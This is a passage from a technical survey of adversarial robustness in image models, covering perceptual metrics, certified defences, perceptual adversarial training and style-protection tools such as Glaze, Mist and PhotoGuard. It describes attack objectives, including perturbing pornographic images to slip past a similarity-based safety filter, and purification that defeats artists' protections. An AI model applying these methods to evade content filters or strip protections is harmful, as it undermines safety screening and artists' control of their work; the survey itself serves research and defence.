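| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

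On NIGHTS, the tuned metric keeps most of its agreement with people under attack, and its clean score is only about one percentage point below DreamSim's. On BAPPS, it does worse under attack than random guessing, probably because the two distances in each comparison are closer together, which makes their order easier to reverse. Unfortunately, BAPPS is the more relevant dataset for setting a budget on adversarial perturbations.

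Robust CLIP has a clearer advantage as a filter. Croce and colleagues classified images as pornographic or safe by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. They then perturbed pornographic images by up to 8/255 to bring their embeddings closer to those of safe ones. The filter caught 5.4% of them with DreamSim, 35.2% with R-LPIPS and 75.0% with CLIP trained by the second method. Without an attack, the robust CLIP filter caught 92.2%.

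### The return of norm budgets

R-LPIPS, BiRQA and the robust CLIP metrics all train on norm-bounded perturbations, and LipSim's certificate is an L2 radius, even though perceptual budgets were supposed to replace norms. This is less circular than it sounds, because the norm bound doesn't have to cover every invisible change. It only has to be small enough that every change within it is invisible, so a good metric's score should barely change.

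The certified radius of 0.141 leaves out the changes that made norms unsatisfactory. In the earlier example of only eight striped pixels, shifting the stripes by one pixel had an L2 norm of 80 levels, or 0.31, which is more than twice that radius.

A Lipschitz bound also protects much better against overstated distances than understated ones. It limits how much a small perturbation can shrink the distance between two different images, but a network that gave every image the same embedding would satisfy the bound too, and all its distances would be zero. Only the training on DreamSim's embeddings and human choices pushes LipSim to separate images that look different, and there is no proof that it always does so.

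### Certificates for classifiers

One well-established way to prove that a classifier's label cannot change under an L2 budget is to build the classifier from Lipschitz layers. A classifier with two categories can output a single score that is positive for one and negative for the other. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that if this score is 1-Lipschitz, its absolute value is a lower limit on the distance to the decision boundary. If the score is 0.3, for example, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.3 can change the label.

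Randomised smoothing works with an ordinary classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and combines the classifier's answers. Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, give the certified L2 radius as

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A is a lower limit on the probability of the most common label, *p*_B is an upper limit on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The probabilities come from a finite sample, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

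An L2 certificate rarely covers every change that an LPIPS budget allows. In the two-value example with the Jacobian diag(10, 1), an LPIPS budget of 1 allows a change of 1.0 in the second value, about three times the radius of 0.32. The mismatch can be much larger in real images, as the understatement attack on LPIPS showed.

A classifier can be certified robust within an LPIPS budget if it uses the same features as LPIPS. If its score is a 1-Lipschitz function of φ(*x*), the activations that LPIPS compares, the score cannot change by more than the unsquared LPIPS distance. With a score of 0.6, no image within a distance of 0.5 can change the label. But this guarantee is meaningful only to the extent that LPIPS matches human perception. If LPIPS overstates the distance of an invisible perturbation as 2, the perturbation lies outside the certified region and may still fool the classifier.

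Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that one existing method for certifying a metric by smoothing needs the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct distance is never longer than a detour. Perceptual metrics generally break this rule, and the approximation used instead makes the guarantee very loose. For LPIPS, the squaring causes the violation, and the unsquared version obeys the rule.

Shumitskaya and colleagues add noise to a metric's features instead of the image. To get an L2 limit on changes to the image, they divide the feature noise σ by the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a change. For a Jacobian of diag(10, 1), that factor is 10, so σ = 0.25 gives a limit of 0.025. The most sensitive direction sets the limit for all the others, which is a serious drawback for a metric as unevenly sensitive as LPIPS. The conversion also treats the network as linear near the image,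 so the result is an estimate rather than a strict proof.

At σ = 0.5, their versions of LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, compared with 0.50 or less for methods that add noise to the image. However, the same σ gives different L2 limits in the two approaches, so these figures aren't a comparison of accuracy at equal protection.

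## Does training under a perceptual budget protect against more attacks?

Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. A classifier trained against small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker bends or recolours the picture, and defenders rarely know which attack they will face. Since a single LPIPS budget covers several kinds of change, training within it might protect against all of them.

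### Weakness outside the training budget

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet-100 against L-infinity perturbations. They tested the classifiers with six other attacks, including warping, simulated fog and simulated snow. They scored each model by comparing its accuracy with the best accuracy achieved by training directly against the same attack. A score of 100 means the two accuracies are equal.

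| L-infinity training budget | Score under L-infinity attack | Average score under six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 added 17 points under L-infinity attack and subtracted almost 5 points under the other attacks. L2 training did better, but its best average was 50.7, about half the specialists' level.

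Models also specialise in particular perturbation sizes within a single norm. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained one CIFAR-10 classifier at 1/255 in L-infinity and another at 8/255. Under attack at 8/255, the first scored 20.5% and the second 43.1%, but on clean images the first scored 93.1% and the second 84.1%. Their own model takes the expected budget as an extra input and adjusts its activations to match. It scored 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255. This largely solves the problem for different sizes of L-infinity perturbation but doesn't address other kinds of change.

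### Perceptual Adversarial Training

Laidlaw and colleagues designed Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) to cover many kinds of change with one budget. It keeps the usual objective of adversarial training and replaces the norm with the unsquared LPIPS distance:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right]$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, and the expectation is an average over training images. Fast-LPA supplies the perturbed images for each batch.

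The two variants of PAT differ in the network used to measure distance. PAT-AlexNet uses a separate, pretrained AlexNet that stays fixed. PAT-self uses the activations of the classifier being trained, so the set of permitted images changes with every update. The classifier is untrained at the start, which Laidlaw and colleagues consider acceptable because LPIPS outperformed L2 in their visibility study even with an untrained network.

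### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

Union accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly under every attack in a set, is the main measure of success here. The four attacks in the CIFAR-10 set are L-infinity at 8/255, L2 at 1, bending and recolouring. The third row below shows a model trained on all four, using whichever attack did the most damage.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Bending | Recolouring | Union |
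|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| All four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| PAT-self | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

PAT scores much higher than norm training in the union column, although it trained on none of the four attacks. PAT-AlexNet even resists bending better than a model trained specifically against bending, which scored 53.9%.

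PAT lowers accuracy under the norm attacks. PAT-self scores 30.2% under L-infinity attack, compared with 49.0% for L-infinity training. Clean accuracy also falls, from 94.8% with ordinary training to 82.4% for PAT-self and 71.6% for PAT-AlexNet. PAT-self's union accuracy is only half a point above that of the model trained on all four attacks, so its advantage over that model is mostly practical. It took a quarter of the training time and needed no list of attacks in advance.

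On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues added the attack on JPEG-compressed images. They set every attack to the middle strength from their visibility study, which was 4/255 for L-infinity.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Bending | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
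| PAT-self | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

L2 training is the stronger baseline on this dataset. PAT-AlexNet has almost the same accuracy as L2 training on clean images and under the L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks. Its union accuracy is higher because it is more robust to bending and recolouring, the two changes that L2 distance measures worst.

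These union figures are upper limits. Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack for the two norms but a single attack for each of the other changes, and a better search might find more images that fool the models.

### Accuracy under perceptual attack

PAT models do much worse against the full Lagrangian attack, LPA, which searches the kind of region they trained on. With an AlexNet budget of 0.5, the best PAT model kept 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. At the same budget, PWCF, the stronger optimiser, later fooled a PAT model on every ImageNet-100 image.

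So PAT makes models more robust to several narrower attacks but not robust within the LPIPS budget, which allows many more changes than those attacks do. On ImageNet-100, LPA fooled the classifier on nearly every image where an L2 or bending attack succeeded, and on many others.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using accuracy under LPA as a guide to general robustness, since the models with the highest LPA accuracy also had the highest union accuracy. It is less reliable for lower-ranked models. On CIFAR-10, manifold regularisation, a defence that doesn't train on attacks, scored 9.1% under LPA and PAT-self scored 2.1%, but their union accuracies were nearly equal, at 21.2% and 21.9%.

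### Perturbing the layers instead of the image

PAT is slow because it has to solve a difficult search problem for every batch. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, replace that problem with an easier one. Suppose LPIPS uses a single layer of the classifier itself. The classifier then has two parts, φ, which turns the image into activations, and *h*, which turns the activations into a label. The LPIPS attack solves

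$$\max_{\delta} \; L(h(\phi(x+\delta)), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

The hard part is finding an image whose activations stay within the limit. Kireev and colleagues drop the image and change the activations directly, by a vector *v*:

$$\max_{v} \; L(h(\phi(x) + v), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

This is an ordinary L2 problem, so the step and projection have one-line formulas, which LPIPS lacks. It is also looser, because some values of *v* correspond to no image. For example, if every possible change to an image moves two activations by equal amounts, a budget of 0.1 lets a real perturbation change them by (0.071, 0.071), but the relaxed attack can also use (0.071, −0.071). Training then covers every real change within the budget, at least in principle, along with some impossible ones.

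When LPIPS uses several layers, the method adds a separate perturbation at each layer, with its own L2 limit. Kireev and colleagues call this relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). They use a single gradient step per batch, so they solve even the relaxed problem only approximately.

They aimed for robustness to common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, which are not optimised against the model. LPIPS suits this purpose better than L2. As corruptions became more severe, LPIPS distance had an average correlation of 0.96 with an ordinary model's error rate, compared with 0.81 for L2. For elastic warping, L2 distance fell as the severity rose.

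The next table gives accuracy on clean and corrupted images. AugMix trains a model on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| PAT | 93.4% | 82.4% | 71.5% | 45.2% |
| L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
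| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.9% | 86.7% | 52.3% |
| AugMix and RLAT | 94.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

RLAT beats L2 training by less than a percentage point on both datasets, so most of the improvement over ordinary training on CIFAR-10 comes from adversarial training with a well-chosen budget. The size of the budget matters more than the distance used to measure it. L-infinity training with a budget of 1/255 reached 82.7% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but with the common budget of 8/255 it reached 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training.

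Adding Gaussian noise to half the training images did better than RLAT, but that comparison favours the noise, because Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions. The ImageNet-100 result is unfair to PAT, because Kireev and colleagues lacked the computing power to tune it and used models that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained against much larger perturbations. RLAT seems most useful as an addition to AugMix, which it improved by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on ImageNet-100.

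RLAT is also much faster than PAT. Training a CIFAR-10 model took 1.8 hours with RLAT and 9.4 hours with PAT, compared with 1.3 hours for single-step norm training and 0.8 hours for ordinary training.

RLAT models also resisted LPA better than PAT models did at LPIPS distances up to 0.2. But Kireev and colleagues chose the settings of both methods for corruption accuracy, which calls for small training budgets, so the result doesn't establish that RLAT could replace PAT against the larger perturbations in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests.

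### Later tests on unforeseen attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues tested PAT on a wider range of attacks in a rewritten version of the 2019 paper on unforeseen adversaries. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has eight main attacks. Two of them, a JPEG attack and a warping attack, resemble ones Laidlaw and colleagues had already used to test PAT, but the other six were new tests for PAT. One of these overlays the image with a pattern like wood grain, and another covers it with coloured polygons. Each attack uses gradient steps to adjust the pattern until the classifier fails. People still labelled 91.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of the clean ones, so the attacks mostly preserve what the pictures show.

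The researchers compared training methods using ResNet-50 classifiers and 100 ImageNet categories.

| Training | Clean | Average under eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2, 18.8 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PAT with regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

The last row adds a penalty for variation in the model's higher-level features. PAT leads L2 training by 1.2 points here. The paper's main text gives the best norm-trained model 22.6% instead of 25.0%, which would make the lead 3.6 points. Both figures are far smaller than the 20-point lead in union accuracy that Laidlaw and colleagues found on ImageNet-100, although an average and a union measure different things. PAT also kept more clean accuracy than L2 training.

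Changing the network or the training data brought larger gains. On the full ImageNet, with L-infinity training at 4/255, a ResNet-50 averaged 7.9% under the eight attacks, while ViT-base, a newer network design, averaged 25.8%. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, L-infinity training at 8/255 gave 41.5%, while training at 4/255 on a much larger set of generated images gave 51.5%. Kaufmann and colleagues did not combine PAT with newer networks or generated data, so it's unclear whether the gains would add up.

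DINOv2, a large network trained on images without labels, had the highest average on the full ImageNet, 27.7%, without adversarial training. That score may be too high because the eight ImageNet-UA attacks all rely on PGD. At 4/255 in L-infinity, ordinary PGD left the model with 15.3% accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Training on several attacks at once

The main alternative to PAT is to train on a list of known attacks. In Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, picking one of four attacks at random for each batch gave a union accuracy of 0.7%. Averaging the loss over all four gave 14.7%, and using only the most damaging one gave 21.4%, but both multiply the training time by the number of attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes a faster approach, E-AT, which picks attacks at random but favours those the model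 is least robust to. It also notes that developers now often fine-tune an existing model for several attacks rather than train one from scratch.

Defending against one type of attack can also conflict with defending against another. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, compared two earlier methods on CIFAR-100. One kept 25.5% accuracy under L-infinity attack but only 2.9% under a colour attack, while the other kept 4.7% and 30.3%, respectively.

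They explain the conflict using *g*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The model must respond to changes that matter for the label, so they require a response of at least *C* along some direction *u*. A small L2 perturbation of size ε raises the loss by up to about ε‖*g*‖, so L2 robustness requires the shortest *g* that still gives this response, which has length *C*/‖*u*‖. For the model to ignore colour changes completely, *g* must also be perpendicular to every colour direction, which makes its length at least *C* divided by the distance from *u* to the space of colour directions.

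Suppose *u* is (3, 4), *C* is 1 and changes along the first axis are pure colour changes. The shortest gradient has length 1/5 without the colour requirement. The requirement forces the gradient to lie along the second axis, where its length is 1/4, so a small L2 perturbation of the same size can do 25% more damage. This argument assumes small perturbations and complete indifference to colour, so it explains why a trade-off can arise but doesn't establish its size in a trained network.

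Xie and colleagues therefore send each image through a part of the network specialised for the kind of attack the image appears to contain. Their model scored 13.6% under the L-infinity attack and 37.4% under the colour attack. They criticise methods such as PAT for widening the range of attacks without dealing with the conflict, and Hou and Liu list PAT among methods with limited gains, but neither group tested it.

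Comparing published scores doesn't answer the question either, because the tests use different attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union accuracy of 39.65% on ImageNet-100, against 37.52% for the better of two rival methods. Its score is higher than PAT's 32.5%, but it covers L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, not the bending and recolouring that PAT handles comparatively well.

Perceptual training is still a good option when the attack is unknown, and it has modestly outperformed norm training on the same network. However, it has not been shown to outperform the methods of 2025 and 2026.

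### Weakness within a broad set

A broad defence may have good average accuracy but still be weak against particular attacks. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a model trained on JPEG attacks averaged 47.8% over twelve kinds of attack, but its union accuracy was 0.7%. PAT, which averaged 26.2% on ImageNet-UA, could have similar gaps.

Union accuracy partly answers this objection, because strength against one attack cannot make up for weakness against another. PAT-self's union accuracy of 32.5% on ImageNet-100 means it classified at least that share of images correctly under each of the five attacks. But the figure covers only those attacks, at the strengths tested. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) used more attacks and strengths. PAT ranked second of 16 models there for worst-case performance, but every model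 did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

A model with a good union score may still do worse against a particular attack than a model trained for that attack. On ImageNet-100, L-infinity training is the better choice for a defender who expects only L-infinity perturbations, with 55.7% accuracy against them compared with 45.0% for PAT-self. But if the attacker bends the image instead, L-infinity training gives only 4.6% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for PAT-self.

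## How do picture-protection tools limit the changes they make?

Someone can copy an artist's style by downloading about twenty of the artist's pictures and fine-tuning an image generator on them, which means training it a little further until it imitates the style. Tools such as Glaze add perturbations to the pictures that make the generator learn the wrong style. An artist may accept a slightly visible perturbation if viewers tolerate it and it gives enough protection.

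*Glaze* argues that shifting a generator's features takes a larger budget than fooling a classifier. These features are the numbers the generator's encoder computes from the image. Because the generator has to rebuild the whole picture from them, they keep more detail than a classifier's features and are harder to shift. However, a partial shift can be enough, because any shift changes what the generator draws, whereas a classifier's label changes only when the image crosses a boundary. An imitator has little use for a picture that mixes two styles.

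### Glaze's objective

Glaze first redraws the artwork *x* in another style *T*, using an existing style-transfer model Ω. It picks *T* at random from styles moderately far from the artist's own. The redrawn picture, Ω(*x*, *T*), shows the same scene and serves only as a target. Glaze then searches for a perturbation δ that gives the original artwork nearly the same features as the target:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\Phi(\Omega(x,T)) - \Phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2 \; + \; \alpha \max(\text{LPIPS}(x, x+\delta) - p,\; 0)$$

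Φ is the feature extractor of an image generator, so the first term measures how far the perturbed artwork's features are from the target's. Because both pictures show the same scene, their features differ mainly in style, so the perturbation budget goes toward changing style rather than objects or layout. The second term is the same kind of penalty as in the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, with *p* as the budget and α as the weight on any excess.

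Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, write the LPIPS limit as a strict constraint, but in the formula above it is a soft bound, and whether the finished picture stays within it depends on α. Suppose the lowest value the first term can reach at an LPIPS distance of *s* is (1 − 5*s*)², and the budget *p* is 0.05. At the budget, the first term falls at a rate of 7.5 per unit of LPIPS. If α is 10, the penalty for going over the budget rises faster than the first term falls, so the best solution is exactly at 0.05. If α is 5, the first term falls faster than the penalty rises until *s* reaches 0.10, so the best solution is at twice the budget. The rate at which the first term falls varies between pictures, so the same α can keep one picture within the budget and let another exceed it.

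### What artists accept

In the Glaze study, 1,156 artists viewed pairs of original and perturbed artworks and said whether they would post the perturbed version on their own website. Artists also compared imitations with the original art and rated how well Glaze had disrupted the imitations. The table combines the two sets of answers.

| LPIPS budget | Willing to post the perturbed picture | Rated the protection successful |
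|---|---|---|
| 0 (no perturbation) | – | 4.6% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% | – |
| 0.05 | over 92% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | – | 95.9% |
| 0.2 | about 33% | 96.1% |

Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increases protection by less than three percentage points but lowers willingness by about 60. The paper uses 0.05 in its main tests. By December 2023, Shan and colleagues, from the same research group, gave 0.07 as the default.

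The 92% figure measures whether artists tolerated the changes, not whether they could see them. Many of these artists saw imitation as a threat to their living, and some wrote that they would give up some image quality for protection. More than 80% said they already used cruder methods, such as watermarks or lower resolution. Their customers might be less willing to accept a loss of quality.

Nightshade, a related tool, uses the same kind of objective for a different purpose. For example, it might alter photographs of dogs so that their features match those of cats. A generator trained on enough of these photographs draws cats when someone asks for dogs. Nightshade keeps its changes within an LPIPS budget of 0.07.

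### PhotoGuard

PhotoGuard protects a photograph from editing rather than a style from imitation. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, designed it for latent diffusion models, which compress an image with an encoder, do their work on the compressed version and then decode the result. PhotoGuard's encoder attack solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

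Here 𝓔 is the encoder, and *z*_target can be the encoding of a plain grey image. The objective resembles Glaze's first term, but PhotoGuard puts a hard L-infinity bound on the perturbation and enforces it with PGD.

After PhotoGuard's encoder attack, an editing model given the prompt "two men in a wedding" may still draw wedding suits in an otherwise unrealistic picture. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack goes further and tries to make the final edited image grey. Computing gradients through the repeated denoising steps takes so much memory that Salman and colleagues use only a few of the steps.

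The PhotoGuard paper compared 60 edits of perturbed images with edits of the clean versions. The average structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.58 with the encoder attack and 0.50 with the diffusion attack, so the perturbations changed the results considerably. Random noise of the same strength gave 0.75, so much of the protection comes from how PhotoGuard chooses the perturbation within its strength limit.

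These results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early open model. *MIRAGE* (2026) notes that research on protecting images from editing has focused on latent diffusion models, and reports that existing protections fail on editors that work differently.

### Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combine an attack on the encoder with one on the diffusion process:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; w\, L_{\text{noise}}(x+\delta) \; - \; \|\mathcal{E}(y) - \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\|_2$$

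*L*_noise is the error the diffusion model makes when it predicts the noise added to an image, *y* is a target image, and *w* sets the balance between the two aims. The choice of *y* affects the protection without using more of the budget. In one test using only the encoder term, Liang and Wu fine-tuned a generator on perturbed Van Gogh paintings and used a standard score called FID to measure how far its pictures were from the originals. FID was 274 with clean paintings, 326 with a black target and 498 with a photograph of a building. The test was small, with 50 generated images per setting.

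Anti-DreamBooth is named after DreamBooth, a method for teaching a generator a new subject, such as a particular person, from a few pictures. Fine-tuning changes the generator, so a perturbation computed against the original version may stop working. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, write the problem as a contest:

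$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \min_\theta \; L_{\text{noise}}(x+\delta;\, \theta)$$

The imitator trains the generator's parameters θ on the perturbed pictures, and the owner chooses the perturbation δ so that the generator's error stays high even after this training. Anti-DreamBooth approximates a solution by repeatedly fine-tuning a copy of the generator for a few steps and then updating the perturbation to raise that copy's error.

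Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, ran both tools with a budget of 8/255. They describe this as the budget from Mist's original evaluation, but Liang and Wu give 17/255. The two figures may differ because diffusion models often take colour values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. This doubles every difference, so 17/255 on that scale would be 8.5/255 on the usual one. Yang and colleagues state that their 16/255 is on the wider scale, equivalent to 8/255 on the usual one.

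### Why Glaze and Mist cannot have equal budgets

Hönig and colleagues explain why Glaze and Mist can't be given the same budget for a fair comparison. One reason is that an LPIPS budget doesn't directly limit the L-infinity norm.

In the earlier two-value example with the Jacobian diag(10, 1), an unsquared LPIPS budget of 1 lets the second value change by up to 1.0. An L-infinity budget would have to be at least 1.0 to allow every change within the LPIPS budget, but it would then also allow (1, 1), which has an LPIPS distance of about 10. To exclude every change over the LPIPS budget, the L-infinity budget could be at most 0.0995. No L-infinity budget allows exactly the same changes as the LPIPS budget, and the gap is different for every picture.

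Measuring the finished pictures doesn't solve the problem. Liang and Wu list Glaze with an L-infinity budget of 20/255 and Mist with 17/255. Glaze sets no such limit, so its figure is presumably the largest change they found in its output. Just one of the 786,432 colour values in a 512×512 picture can determine that maximum.

Another approach would be to measure the LPIPS distance of a picture perturbed by Mist and set that as Glaze's budget. But Glaze's bound is soft, so the result could exceed the budget. The public program also offers only three settings, Default, Medium and High, and its developers did not share code that would have allowed finer control.

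Hönig and colleagues therefore ran Mist and Anti-DreamBooth at 8/255 and Glaze at High. They judged by eye that Glaze altered the pictures as much as the other two tools or less. For each of ten artists, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures, without trying to remove the perturbations, and compared its output with that of a model trained on unprotected pictures. The table shows how often people preferred the output of the model trained on protected pictures. A tool that gave no protection would score about 50%, and lower figures mean stronger protection.

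| Tool | Setting | Preferred for quality | Preferred for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 8/255 | 9.0% | 19.4% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 8/255 | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| Glaze | High | 22.2% | 30.8% |

Glaze protected least in this test, but it may also have changed the pictures least, so the figures don't establish which tool protects best for a given amount of visible change. This mattered little to Hönig and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know whether an imitator could remove the perturbations each tool makes at a strong setting.

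The results also differ from Glaze's own evaluation, which by the researchers' calculation implies a score of at most 10% on this measure. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to small changes in the fine-tuning software. The protection a budget provides therefore depends partly on the imitator's software.

### AntiPure and LPIPS at a fixed norm budget

Tools that use a norm are easier to compare. Yang and colleagues gave five of them the same L-infinity budget, equivalent to 8/255, and measured the LPIPS distance between clean and perturbed face photographs. One of the five was their own tool, AntiPure, which attacks the purifier that an imitator might use before fine-tuning. AntiPure raises the purifier's noise-prediction error, adds fine detail to small patches of its output, and makes the purifier respond similarly at different noise levels.

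The table gives LPIPS distances for two collections of photographs, CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2, each measured with two backbones. AdvDM is a forerunner of Mist, and SimAC is a variant of Anti-DreamBooth.

| Tool | CelebA-HQ, AlexNet | CelebA-HQ, VGG | VGGFace2, AlexNet | VGGFace2, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.202 | 0.306 | 0.234 | 0.392 |
| Mist | 0.147 | 0.276 | 0.221 | 0.522 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.202 | 0.332 | 0.273 | 0.405 |
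| SimAC | 0.175 | 0.305 | 0.215 | 0.412 |
| AntiPure | 0.139 | 0.284 | 0.176 | 0.388 |

AntiPure has the lowest LPIPS distance in three of the four columns, although its objective does not limit LPIPS. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its emphasis on fine detail, which leaves broader shapes alone. But the ranking depends on the backbone. On VGGFace2, Mist ranks in the middle with AlexNet and has by far the highest distance with VGG.

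Even the lowest distance in the table is nearly three times Glaze's 0.05. This suggests that the two budgets are far from equivalent, but it doesn't prove that a budget of 8/255 is more visible than Glaze's, because the pictures are different and Glaze may use another backbone.

AntiPure's advantage in protection is modest. After purification and DreamBooth fine-tuning on CelebA-HQ, the generated faces had an average similarity to the real person of 0.611 with AntiPure and 0.642 with Anti-DreamBooth. With clean photographs and no purification, the average was 0.694. AntiPure also needs access to the purifier's parameters.

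### Smooth surfaces

The main benefit of a perceptual budget is flexibility. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *IMPRESS* that LPIPS allows larger changes in some parts of an image than a norm would, as long as the whole image still looks similar to the original. In an oil painting, for example, a tool can put more of the perturbation into thick brushstrokes.

Cartoons and anime have large flat areas with little texture to hide a perturbation. Noise there should use up an LPIPS budget quickly, so a tool would have to accept either weaker protection or a more visible change. Glaze's developers announced that version 2.0 gave better protection, especially for this kind of art. When Hönig and colleagues tried it on one cartoon-style artist's work, they found the perturbations more visible than before and spread evenly over the pictures. That fits the expected trade-off, but it is only the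 researchers' own impression of a single artist's work.

LPIPS also averages over the whole picture, so a limit on it can permit an obvious change in a small flat area. Suppose a quarter of a painting is sky. If the local LPIPS distance is 0.14 in the sky and 0.02 elsewhere, the average is 0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.05. The painting meets Glaze's budget even though the distance in the sky is nearly three times the average.

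Norm-based tools can also produce visible noise. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes Mist's changes as more noticeable than Glaze's, especially at high strength, and notes that Mist has had less testing with users. According to *DCT-Shield* (2025), a larger pixel budget helps a protective perturbation survive JPEG compression but makes the picture noisy.

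### Using both limits together

A tool can apply a norm budget and an LPIPS budget together. The norm budget caps the change at every pixel, including those in the sky, while the LPIPS budget limits patterns that the backbone responds to strongly. Using both rules out some harmless changes. That would weaken a robustness test meant to cover everything an attacker might do, but it matters less to an artist, who needs only one perturbation that works.

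In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) use a version of Mist with an L-infinity budget of 2/255 and an LPIPS limit. Over 100 paintings, the clean and perturbed versions had an average LPIPS distance of 0.010, an SSIM of 0.990 and a PSNR of 45.1 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 1.4 pixel levels out of the 2 allowed. They had to amplify the difference forty times to make it visible in an illustration.

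A perturbation this small gives little protection by itself. Kang and colleagues edited the clean and perturbed versions of each painting with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found an average LPIPS distance of 0.225 between the results, which they consider no protection. They then retrained the model's encoder and decoder to turn perturbed pictures into a high-contrast pattern, which raised the distance to 0.751. The perturbation can be very faint because it now works mainly as a signal that the model is trained to detect. However, this method requires the model developer's cooperation, and an imitator can avoid it by using a different model.

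## How is a purified image kept close to its input?

A purifier has only the perturbed image to work from. Changing that image too little leaves the perturbation in place, while changing it too much removes details that a classifier or image generator needs.

Some purifiers limit how far the output can be from the input, using a distance budget like the ones that limit attacks. Others control only the amount of noise they add, or copy chosen parts of the input into the output.

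### DiffPure's noise level

DiffPure adds random noise to the perturbed image *x′* and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. After *t* steps of added noise, the image is

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x' + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \xi$$

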